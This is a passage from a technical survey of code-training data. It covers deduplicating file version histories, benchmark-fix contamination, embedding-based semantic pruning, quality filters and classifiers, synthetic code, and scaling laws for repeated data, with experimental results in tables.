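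For longer histories, Singhal and colleagues write out the first version of a file, then each change in order, and then the final version. In this format, `utils.py` would appear in full twice instead of 30 times. Having to produce the final version from the changes trains the model to track a file through a long series of edits. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a more compact form for Python, in which each edit gives a passage to find and its replacement.

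### Whether near-copies act like copies

Chopra trained no models, so the study measures how much text repeats but not how much the repetition harms a model. Its estimate of that harm comes from research on exact repeats. If near-identical versions had the same effect, a file that appears in 26 versions would be about as useful for training as 13 different files. The Stack's experiment, in which removing near-duplicates improved every score, also suggests that near-copies do harm, but it used snapshots of code rather than version histories.

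There is more direct evidence for memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. They then tested how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones that were not in the training data. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the test ranks a passage from the training data as more familiar than an unseen one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

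A passage that occurred once gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced, 0.68. The model evidently combined what it learned from the different versions. On this evidence, 30 versions of `utils.py` could lead a model to memorise the unchanged parts almost as strongly as 30 exact copies would. But the experiment used prose and measured memorisation, so it doesn't show whether training on many versions of a file would make a model write worse code.

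### Benchmark fixes in later versions

Version histories also make the finished model harder to test, because it may have seen a benchmark's solutions in training. SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, consists of 2,294 real bug reports from 12 Python projects, and the fixes are public. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated tasks lowers the ten best scores on that benchmark by up to 11.8%.

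Suppose version 22 of `utils.py` contains a fix that solves a benchmark task. Programmers rarely undo a fix, so versions 23 to 30 contain it too. Removing version 22 by its hash leaves eight copies of the fix in the corpus.

For the 2,229 SWE-bench tasks with a usable fix, Chopra counted how many later versions of the changed files still contained the fix. A version counted if it kept, word for word, at least 90% of the substantial lines the fix added. The median fix was present in 18 later versions, or 24 when Chopra included other branches (parallel lines of development within a repository). Within a year of the fix, the median was 8.

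Near-deduplication reduces the number of copies of a fix but may not remove them all, because it always keeps one version from each group of near-duplicates. Sorting versions newest first makes the fix more likely to remain, because the newest version is kept and almost always contains it. Developers therefore need a separate step that searches every version in the corpus, on every branch, for the lines the fix added. Snapshot corpora need this step too, because the latest version of a file usually includes its past fixes.

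The order of the two steps determines what remains. If the search runs first, it deletes versions 22 to 30 of `utils.py`, and deduplication then keeps version 21, which is out of date but doesn't contain the answer. If deduplication runs first, it keeps version 30, which the search then deletes, leaving at most a much older version. Searching after deduplication takes far less computation, since only about two copies' worth of text remains instead of 19 or 89. Chopra inferred these outcomes from how the software chooses files and did not run the two steps.

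A simpler precaution is to exclude the benchmark's projects. Singhal and colleagues remove the SWE-bench repositories and their forks from their repository data. This can still miss individual files that people have copied into unrelated projects. Chopra did not count these copies. A text search can find them, but it is less reliable for very short fixes. Among fixes with one or two substantial lines, 9% matched code that existed before the fix, so deleting every file the search matches would also remove some harmless ones.

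## Code that repeats in meaning but not in wording

Hashes and MinHash compare wording, so neither can reliably find semantic duplicates. The function `total`, for example, shares no five-word sequence with the version that uses a formula instead of a loop. Such duplicates seem to be common. Meeus and colleagues took Python functions from OLMo 3's mid-training data and searched the Python part of that data for near-duplicates. Functions that the model did not reproduce averaged 0.2 near-duplicates in wording and about 14 that software judged similar in meaning but not in wording. Functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different wording had six times as many semantic duplicates.

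### Embeddings, clusters and pruning

The usual search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

If each list of numbers is drawn as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when their arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A file's nearest neighbour is the other file with the highest cosine similarity to it.

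*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) bases a deduplication method on this idea. The method embeds every document with a small language model, then uses k-means to sort the embeddings into k clusters. K-means places k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. Within each cluster, the method compares all pairs, treats those above a chosen cosine similarity as duplicates, and keeps one document from each group of duplicates.

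Comparing files only within clusters makes the search practical. An early release of The Stack has 12.6 million Python files, which form 79 trillion pairs. If the files were spread evenly over 11,000 clusters, the number Abbas and colleagues used for text, only 7.2 billion pairs would need to be compared. However, the software misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues decided how much data to keep, then adjusted the similarity threshold on a tenth of the clusters until it gave that amount. They did not choose it to mark the point above which two texts mean the same. On C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, models trained on the pruned data matched the baseline with 10 to 15% less compute. At strict thresholds, the method mostly found templated pages that differed in a few words, such as a place name. Looser thresholds also removed separately written advertisements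 for the same brand of shoes.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) noticed that templated pages could fill whole clusters. Their method removes a quarter of the documents with SemDeDup, clusters the rest again, and then drops the most typical documents, those closest to the cluster centres. A model with 6.7 billion parameters reached the baseline's performance in 20% fewer training steps. That saved about 4,300 GPU hours, while embedding the documents took 888. However, the model became worse at predicting held-out web pages, many of which resembled the documents D4 had removed.

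SemDeDup is still in use, and NVIDIA offers it in its data-preparation software. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web collection whose makers remove repeated wording, then semantic duplicates. They keep more technical documents by applying a softer rule to similarities between 0.90 and 1.00 instead of a fixed cut-off such as 0.95.

### What embeddings miss in code

Deleting one character from `total`, so that `i <= n` becomes `i < n`, makes the function add the numbers only up to n − 1. For n = 5 it returns 10 instead of 15. A reliable measure of meaning would place the formula version close to the original and the broken version further away. An embedding may do the opposite, because the broken loop looks almost exactly like the working one.

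Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, damaged Python files from The Stack in four ways and measured how often each change moved a file to a different one of 100 clusters. Removing closing brackets moved 77% of files, and renaming some uses of a variable so that they no longer matched the rest moved 89%. Shifting array positions by one moved 23%, and reversing comparisons, such as changing `==` to `!=`, moved only 2%. Some files may contain no comparison to reverse. The 100 clusters are also a coarse scale, but reversing comparisons noticeably changed the distance to the cluster centre in only 2% of files as well. A vulnerable function and its repaired version can differ only in a comparison like this, so semantic pruning could delete the repair.

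Yang and colleagues also tested pruning. They used various rules to remove 20% of the Python files, then continued pre-training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest.

| Files removed | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| 20% at random | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| 20% by SemDeDup | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| 20% by D4 | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| 20% from small clusters or far from centres | 28.0% | 33.0% |

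On HumanEval, SemDeDup did worse than deleting files at random. The loss of 4.3 points is only about seven problems out of 164, and the loss on MBPP was much smaller. The rule in the last row, which removes unusual files rather than typical ones, did best on HumanEval, but the team chose its setting by comparing the scores of several settings on these same tests.

File length may explain part of SemDeDup's poor result. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Brevity is the soul of wit*, found that StarEncoder, the code-embedding model used in these experiments, gives most short files similar embeddings. The 20% of files that SemDeDup removed held only 5.7% of the tokens, so their average length was less than a third of the average for all files. Fuzz harnesses are also short, so such an embedding model could make unrelated harnesses look like duplicates.

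Newer embedding models have not solved the problem. Meeus and colleagues tested several against the results of running the code, using Python functions and a model's attempts to complete them. No measure they tried, including the embeddings, had a correlation above 0.53 with the code's behaviour. The embedding models gave very similar results, so checking one against another would add little.

With the cut-off set to flag 1% of the pairs that behaved differently, the best language model acting as judge found 68% of the pairs that behaved alike, substantially more than the embeddings found. But only 2% of all pairs behaved alike, so about 42% of the pairs this judge flagged would actually behave differently. That error rate should be lower among pairs that a search has already picked out as similar.

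Recent evidence for removing repeated wording is stronger. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing repeated passages from web pages that contain code raised the average score on five tests, four of them for programming, from 38.0 to 41.4.

### When a translation acts as a copy

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether two texts are duplicates depends on the model as well as the texts. They compared gradients, which training uses to adjust a model's parameters. A text's gradient lists how the loss on that text would change with each parameter. If two texts' gradients point in the same direction, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other.

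The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens, and translated them into Chinese, French and German with Google's translation service. They also altered the English text, for example by deleting 5% of the words or capitalising every other letter. For a range of models, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered version. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as the baseline.

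In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, and sometimes less, so the language of a text mattered more than its content. In stronger models, the gradients of translations were consistently more alike than those of unrelated pages. The same change happened during training, and larger models made it in fewer steps.

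A comparable test for code might use a C function and its Rust translation, or `total` and its formula version. Kazdan and colleagues tested only prose, so their work doesn't show how soon code models reach this point.

### Crowding in large and synthetic collections

The researchers then tested how much closer texts get to each other as a corpus grows. They embedded about 190 million web pages from a deduplicated collection and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages. In each sample, they measured the average distance between a page and its nearest neighbour, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For N embeddings spread evenly in d dimensions, this distance is proportional to N^(−2/d). With 128 dimensions, ten times as many pages would reduce it by only 3.5%.

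The measured gap shrank steadily up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond ten million. Small groups of similar pages could produce this pattern. Suppose ten pages in the whole collection have the same meaning. If one of them is in a sample of a million, there is a 5% chance that at least one of the other nine is too. In a sample of 100 million, the chance is 99.9%. A corpus builder who checks only a small sample may therefore badly underestimate how much repetition the full corpus contains.

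Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic collection of 44 million documents. The gap began to shrink faster than the trend at about a tenth of the size. Generating more data may therefore not make up for scarce data, because new wording does not guarantee new content. But the result comes from a single collection of prose, and the researchers did not train a model on it to measure the harm.

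### Effective sample size

To combine these two findings, Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for how many independent documents a training set is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents drawn and K is the number of different meanings they come from. The value ρ measures how closely the model's gradients agree for two wordings of the same meaning, after subtracting the part that all texts share. When ρ is 0, the model treats the two wordings as unrelated, and when ρ is 1, it treats them as exact copies.

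Take a million documents drawn from 500,000 meanings, so that (n − 1)/K is almost exactly 2. With ρ at 0.2, the denominator is 1.4 and about 714,000 documents count as independent. With ρ at 0.8, it is 2.6 and the number falls to about 385,000. The corpus is the same in both cases. It is more repetitive for the stronger model because that model's gradients depend more on what a text means and less on how it is worded. Adding documents without adding meanings also helps the stronger model less:

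| Documents drawn from 500,000 meanings | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 714,000 | 385,000 |
| 10 million | 2.0 million | 588,000 |
| No limit | 2.5 million | 625,000 |

These values of ρ are illustrative and were not measured on particular models. The formula works best when all meanings are about equally common. Otherwise, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the corpus. A single template that made up 1% of the documents would reduce K from 500,000 to about 9,800, even if the other 99% stayed as varied as before. Code contains many templates, so the formula is of little use until near-deduplication has removed the largest groups.

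Nobody can directly count the distinct meanings in a real corpus, but the similarity between nearest neighbours gives an estimate. The calculation uses a random sample of N documents and three similarities: M, the average between nearest neighbours in the sample; m₀, the average expected if the sample had no duplicates; and m₊, the typical similarity between known duplicates.

q = (M − m₀)/(m₊ − m₀)

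K ≈ (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q))

The first line estimates the share of documents that have a duplicate in the sample. If M = 0.75, m₀ = 0.70 and m₊ = 0.95, that share is 0.2, and a sample of 100,000 documents gives a K of about 448,000. For code, a builder could get m₊ from pairs of functions that behave alike when run.

### Training runs with exact repeats

Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They sampled web pages at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of data, and compared them with models that saw almost no repeats.

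Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the held-out loss of larger models rose increasingly far above the baseline. A forecast based on the small runs would therefore have been too optimistic. Correcting for pool size reduced the average forecast error to 0.77%, or to 0.90% when the pool size was estimated from nearest neighbours.

These runs test the effect of repetition more than the effect of shared meaning. The larger models also trained for longer, so they repeated the same pages more often. At 20 tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per page, the smallest model would train on each page in the smallest pool about 7 times, and the largest about 69 times. Exact copies also have identical gradients in every model. The runs therefore cannot show that reworded copies harm stronger models more. The evidence for that comes from the gradient tests and the formula, and it covers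 only web prose.

### Deciding what to prune

Semantic pruning mainly saves compute. A saving of 10 to 20% matters a lot in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but much less in a narrow field, where removing a fifth of 100 million tokens saves only 20 million per epoch. Pruning might also reduce functional memorisation, as Meeus and colleagues suggest, but they did not train a model to test this.

Pruning brings little benefit and may delete the only example of something useful, such as a repaired function or a harness that tests an unusual option. A builder in a field like fuzzing therefore has good reason not to delete files based on embedding similarity alone. The clusters can still help the builder find large families of templated files, inspect them, and limit each family to a few examples.

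Someone who wants to prune can first run a sample of the code. For each function, Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent set up whatever the code needed, write ten test inputs and compare the results, including errors and changes to files. At least eight inputs had to run successfully, cover 80% of the original function's lines and produce at least two different results. The agent reached a verdict for about 90% of functions.

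Checking for duplicates requires stricter rules than checking for memorisation. Ten small inputs would run every line of `total` without showing that its Type III clone rejects large numbers, so the inputs should cover both versions. A builder should also treat two functions as different if any of their outputs differ, whereas Meeus and colleagues accept 80% agreement.

If 300 randomly chosen pairs all behave alike, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pairs marked for pruning differ on tests of this kind. Meeus and colleagues report two minutes per Python function and five per Rust function, so checking 300 pairs would take roughly 10 to 25 hours of agent time. Rare kinds of file, such as harnesses, need their own samples because a random sample of the whole corpus might contain none.

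Even when a pair passes, both versions may be worth keeping. `total` and its formula version return the same results for ordinary inputs, but only the formula version shows a model how to compute them without a loop.

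## Filtering code for quality

A corpus without duplicates can still contain a lot of code that a model should not imitate, so most developers also filter for quality, usually after deduplication. Depending on the developer, quality may mean that code parses, runs without other files, contains logic rather than settings or data, teaches something, has active maintainers or has no known flaws.

A file can meet one of these criteria and fail another. *Seed-Coder* describes a Python function that prints a message for a given temperature. It parses and has a clear description, but it never prints "Freezing" because its first condition requires a number that is both below 0 and above 1. Another script, which controls an LED display, consists largely of lists of numbers that look meaningless until someone blanks out the zeros and commas to reveal a pattern. Experts also disagree about whether long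 comments explain code or dilute it, and whether a short file of library calls is trivial or a useful building block.

### Rules

The simplest filters are fixed rules. Huang and colleagues wrote about 130 for OpenCoder, compared with about 15 for each of the first two versions of The Stack. Some apply to any text, such as limits on file size, and others to all code or to one of eight languages. Typical rules remove a file in these cases:

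| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Over 40% hexadecimal characters | Little logic |
| `assert` in over 40% of lines | Probably a simple, repetitive test file |
| Placeholders such as `TODO` in over 1% of lines | The model may write placeholders instead of code |
| Imports in over 30% of lines (Python) | Little logic |
| Does not parse (Python) | Syntax errors |

The thresholds vary somewhat by language and can be strict for short files. At a 1% threshold, a single `TODO` removes any file of fewer than 100 lines.

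To set the thresholds, the team calculated every rule's score for every file. For each rule, they then looked at the files that only that rule would remove, and dropped the rule if removing those files didn't improve the data. Finally, they used a strong language model to measure how predictable a sample of the remaining files was, and inspected the most and least predictable ones. They consider very predictable files too simple and think very unpredictable ones may have no pattern to learn.

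Huang and colleagues tested the resulting corpus, RefineCode, by training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on it and another on the training edition of The Stack v2, for up to 600 billion tokens. The RefineCode model learned markedly faster, but they show this only as curves. In UltraData-Code, Tu and colleagues report scores from a shorter test, in which they continued the pre-training of a model with about 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens from one corpus or the other. Its average score on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with more unit tests was 25.2% with RefineCode and 17.8% with The Stack v2. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the rules, because the corpora also differ in their sources, deduplication and amount of web text.

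### Classifiers and scores

Rule-based filters catch only the problems someone has defined. A model can judge the code instead, an approach that became popular with Microsoft's phi-1 in 2023. *Arctic-SnowCoder* (Wei, Han and Samdani, 2024) describes how GPT-4 rated the educational value of sample files and a small classifier learned to predict these ratings from embeddings. Phi-1's developers used the classifier to select code from The Stack and Stack Overflow, and added textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 performed well after training on little more than 50 billion tokens.

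Current open corpora are still filtered with a large model that labels a sample and a smaller one that labels the rest. Stack-Edu contains the files from The Stack v2 that a classifier rated as having teaching value. According to *CodeGraph* (2026), it holds about 167 million files and 125 billion tokens in 15 languages, including the text format Markdown.

The Seed-Coder team had a large model score 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict the scores, then removed only the lowest-scoring tenth of files to preserve variety. Deduplication and syntax checks had already removed about 98% of the raw data. For the last part of training, the team selected 130 billion tokens more strictly. They also trained the classifier for that step on negative examples chosen to be difficult, such as files with high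 scores but no comments.

Tu and colleagues tested whether readable code is the most useful. They applied the Seed-Coder scoring prompt to Python files and trained another classifier to find "algorithmic relevance", meaning computation or problem-solving that a reader can follow within the file. Then they ran the same 10-billion-token test on different selections.

| Python files kept | Average score |
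|---|---|
| All | 25.2% |
| Quality score of at least 3 out of 10 | 24.0% |
| Algorithmically relevant | 37.1% |
| Relevant, without generated or empty files | 38.3% |
| Relevant, with the quality threshold | 36.8% |
| Relevant, with both restrictions | 43.1% |

Filtering by quality score alone did not help, but the threshold removed only about 8% of files, so a stricter one might have had more effect. Selecting for algorithms helped a great deal. However, this selection also made the training data more like the tests, which consist of short algorithmic problems. The increase from 38.3% to 43.1% in the last row is hard to interpret because nearly all of it came from HumanEval and its extended version.

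Wei and colleagues directly studied the resemblance between training data and tests. They trained several classifiers on different examples of good code, used each to select about 10 billion tokens from the same corpus, and continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. EvoEval is a set of 500 problems made by altering existing ones.

| Basis for choosing the files | HumanEval | MBPP | EvoEval |
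|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 33.9% | 7.4% |
| Random choice | 15.9% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Educational value | 19.5% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| Similar to synthetic high-quality files | 19.5% | 33.9% | 9.2% |
| Similar to educational files and answers to coding requests | 21.3% | 37.3% | 10.4% |
| Similar to synthetic high-quality files and answers to coding requests | 22.0% | 40.2% | 11.6% |

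Selecting for educational value raised the score on HumanEval and lowered it on MBPP, so a filter can improve one skill and weaken another even when the tests are similar. The researchers also found that classifiers that more reliably ranked benchmark solutions above random code generally led to better models. Wei and colleagues conclude that high-quality data is data that resembles the model's eventual use, which would make a file's quality depend on the model being trained.

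### Popularity

Filtering code by GitHub stars is easier than judging the code itself, but as described earlier, it made OpenCoder's model worse. The filter discarded plenty of well-structured code and algorithms. SantaCoder's developers had earlier found that filtering by stars did harm.

Some developers still filter by popularity where data is plentiful and the code is hard to judge. For its commit data, the Seed-Coder team accepted only repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. That left 140,000 repositories with 74 million commits. The team doesn't report a comparison with less popular projects. In a field with only about a thousand repositories, such thresholds could remove most of the data.

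### Rewriting code with a model

Developers can have a model improve a poor file, or write something new based on it, instead of discarding it. Huang and colleagues had a strong model write self-contained functions with tests, using algorithmic files as starting points, and kept only the functions that passed. Tu and colleagues turned files into exercises with a task, an analysis, a solution and tests. This produced about 150 billion tokens, but they trained their main models only on the tasks and solutions.

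The benefit depends on what the synthetic code replaces. Tu and colleagues trained models on equal parts of natural and synthetic Python, again for 10 billion tokens in total. The other synthetic corpora come from the SwallowCode-v2 and CodeAlchemy projects.

| Synthetic half | With unselected natural code | With selected natural code |
|---|---|---|
| None (all natural) | 25.2% | 43.1% |
| CodeAlchemy, three versions | 27.0–31.2% | 36.3–39.6% |
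| SwallowCode-v2 | 32.2% | 42.0% |
| UltraData-Code exercises | 40.9% | 46.4% |

Every synthetic corpus outperformed unselected code, but only the team's own exercises outperformed selected code. Those exercises also have the advantage of resembling the tests, which present a task and ask for a solution. In a separate comparison, rewriting existing code scored 45.9% and writing textbook-style exercises scored 43.9%. Pairing a textbook-style task with rewritten code from the same source file scored 46.4%, the same as the team's main method. None of these experiments shows whether synthetic code helps with large projects.

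### Better data at the end of training

OpenCoder saved some of its best data for the annealing stage. Of the 100 billion tokens used in that stage, 84% came from the ordinary mixture, 12.4 billion from algorithmic files found by searching for terms such as "leetcode" and "def solution", and 3.6 billion from synthetic data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model annealed without the algorithmic and synthetic data did much worse on HumanEval and MBPP. OpenCoder gives only curves for this experiment too, and files containing terms like "def solution" closely resemble the problems in these tests.

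Wei and colleagues built a training run around this idea. Their model first trained on 500 billion tokens from a corpus of 400 billion unique tokens. It then made four passes over the best 12.5 billion tokens of the same corpus, and finished with 5 billion tokens of synthetic code written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. BigCodeBench, in the last column, has 1,140 practical tasks that often require external libraries.

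| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-SnowCoder, first stage | 1.3 billion | 500 billion | 14.0% | 27.8% | 10.3% |
| After the second stage | 1.3 billion | 550 billion | 21.3% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| After the third stage | 1.3 billion | 555 billion | 28.0% | 42.9% | 19.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 31.7% | 43.7% | 14.3% |
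| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 28.7% | 48.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 7 trillion | 31.1% | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 3.3–4.3 trillion | 27.4% | 49.2% | 21.4% |

The finished Arctic-SnowCoder model and StarCoder2 differed by one problem on HumanEval+, although Arctic-SnowCoder used about a sixth of the training tokens or less. It scored lower than StarCoder2 on the other two tests. Phi-1.5, a successor to phi-1, did better than Arctic-SnowCoder on textbook-like problems but worse on practical ones, which fits the view that quality depends on the intended use.

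The last stage made up less than 1% of training but brought the largest gain on BigCodeBench. Wei and colleagues stress that all their data derives from the same corpus and so adds little new knowledge. However, Llama 3.1 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the code it generated could pass on some of what it had learned. The total of 555 billion tokens therefore understates the training behind the result.

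### A small clean corpus or a large rough one

A stricter filter leaves less data, so a training run of fixed length has to repeat it more often. Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying how many of the best files they used while keeping the second stage of training at 50 billion tokens.

| Unique tokens | Passes | HumanEval | MBPP | EvoEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1 | 17.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% |
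| 25 billion | 2 | 23.2% | 42.1% | 9.2% |
| 16.7 billion | 3 | 23.8% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| 12.5 billion | 4 | 26.2% | 40.2% | 12.8% |
| 10 billion | 5 | 20.1% | 43.9% | 10.4% |

Four passes gave the best result on two tests and five passes on the third. The gap between four and five passes on HumanEval is only ten problems, so the table doesn't establish the exact best number. But the results suggest that training on better files a few times can work better than training once on a broader selection.

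Filtered data can lose its advantage as training gets longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs, and a widely used filter kept about a tenth. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million examples, the model trained on unfiltered data did better. By then, each pair had been used about 35 times in the filtered training and only three or four times in the unfiltered training.

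A model learns less from each repeat of an example, until a new example of lower quality becomes more useful. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that the best filter depends on how much compute is available. Their exact crossover point may not apply to code, because their training method compares each image-text pair with many others.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Most scaling laws treat all data as equally good, as *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) points out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, include both quality and repetition. They divided English web text into six groups by quality and estimated how much information a model gains from a mixture:

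information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

The sum runs over the groups. M is the number of unique tokens used from a group, R is how often they repeat on average, and K is the total number of training tokens. The value f measures information per token, and each group's f is about 40% of the next better group's. The value λ grows with model size. As R rises, the last factor approaches 1 and further repeats add almost nothing. This happens sooner for larger models, so they benefit earlier from new, lower-quality text.

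Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 training runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss for new mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. They then used it to search for the best mixtures from a source of 500 billion tokens. The number of passes in the last column follows from their figures.

| Model size | Training tokens | From the best 5% of text | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the best 5% |
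|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | under 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

The recommended mixtures are broader for longer training and for larger models, but they still contain almost nothing from the lower 60% of the text. These recommendations are predictions, and the team trained a model on only one of them. That model had 2.5 billion parameters and did better than the alternatives they tried. Their sampling method never gives a worse group a larger share than a better one, which may be why the first two shares are often nearly equal.

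Tu and colleagues' results for code seem to show the opposite. In 11 languages, models trained on selected code outscored those trained on unselected code by 7.8 points after 10 billion training tokens and by 20 points after 100 billion. But the selected corpus has about 400 billion tokens, so even the longer run used only a quarter of it. Repetition becomes a problem only when the good data runs out, which happens almost immediately in a narrow field. Suppose a fuzzing corpus has 50 million tokens and a strict filter keeps 5 million. Training on 200 million tokens would then take 40 passes over the filtered corpus but only four over the original.

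### Unusual code and general filters

Loss of data is a smaller problem than loss of the wrong data. A fuzzing corpus should include malformed inputs, code that crashes and short programs that do little except call a library. General filters treat all of these as signs of poor quality. Here is a minimal harness for Atheris, a fuzzer for Python:

```python
import sys
import atheris
import image_parser

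def test_one_input(data):
    image_parser.parse(data)

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one_input)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

OpenCoder's 30% rule would remove the harness because three of its nine lines are imports. A harness with more code around the same calls would pass. The rule against files with many `assert` lines could remove tests that check for old bugs, and the syntax rule would remove deliberately broken programs that people use to test a Python interpreter.

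Quality filters are particularly likely to remove inputs that crash a program, because programmers often store them as encoded text. Tu and colleagues reject any file with a run of more than 1,024 characters of hexadecimal or similar encoding. At two characters per byte, this excludes crashing inputs longer than 512 bytes. The team also deletes invalid characters from files that contain only a few. If those characters caused the crash, the file would remain in the corpus but no longer reproduce it. A model that rewrites code for clarity could similarly repair a bug that the example was meant to show.

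Scoring models are likely to have the same bias. The Seed-Coder criteria penalise logical errors and large amounts of hard-coded data, and a program that reproduces a crash may contain both. The selected edition of UltraData-Code also leaves out C, which is the most common language in the archive after initial screening, with 18% of the files.

No study appears to have measured how much this harms a specialised model. The experiments above tested general programming, and none used a security or fuzzing task to compare models trained with and without harnesses or crashing inputs. The risk is therefore an inference from the filtering rules, supported by the finding that an educational filter can raise one test score while lowering another.

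Dataset builders can estimate how many fuzzing harnesses and crash reproducers a quality filter would remove by running it on a few hundred known examples, without training a model. If it removes too many, a separate threshold for these files may help. The Seed-Coder team took this approach with web pages after finding that their scoring model favoured neatly formatted documentation over useful forum discussions. Another option is to train a classifier on good examples from the field itself, as Wei and colleagues did.

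Either approach requires access to files that a general filter would have removed. Hugging Face publishes a full edition of The Stack v3, which contains more than 110 terabytes of code that has not been filtered for quality. It includes the signals used for filtering, so a specialist can apply different rules. It has only placeholder entries for files excluded at an earlier stage, so a builder would have to retrieve that code from its original source.

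## How many times the same code can be trained on

How often a model must train on the same code depends partly on how much data it needs, and code models seem to need far more than prose models.

### How much data code needs

The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which researchers call the Chinchilla law, predicts held-out loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

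loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. For prose, the best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter, but the web-text models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did best with 10 to 12.

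In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens from OpenCoder's corpus to find the balance for code. They fitted a more flexible formula to the results and checked it with three larger runs that used equal compute.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
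| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The formula had predicted that 150 tokens per parameter would be best. The losses differ by less than 2%, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the usual ratio for prose was clearly not the best here. According to the formula, the best ratio also rises with compute. Even at 150, a model with 7 billion parameters would need just over a trillion tokens, more than The Stack v2 contains.

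Luo and colleagues attribute this need for data to the repetitiveness of code. A model learns the common patterns early and then has to process a lot of routine code before it encounters anything new. They did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing more and less repetitive code.

The need for data also varies by programming language. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (a different paper with the same main title), Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, each on one of seven languages, which did not include C or C++. Python models gained the most from extra data and parameters, and Rust models gained much less. The estimated loss floor, E in the formula above, was lowest for C# and highest for Python.

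### Two early results that seem to conflict

In 2022, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that repeating a small part of the training data many times does marked harm. A year later, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on a whole corpus for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data. They expressed the declining value of repeats as a number of effective tokens:

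effective tokens = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*)))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates that four epochs on the same data are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and that 16 are worth 10.6. By the same estimate, repetition can add the equivalent of at most 15.4 times the unique tokens, so the total never exceeds 16.4 times, however long training continues.

The experiments differed in how often the model saw each repeated token. The amount of repetition cannot explain why their results differ, since three quarters of the training tokens are repeats in a four-epoch run, while only about a tenth of the tokens in the 2022 experiments came from the repeated part of the data.

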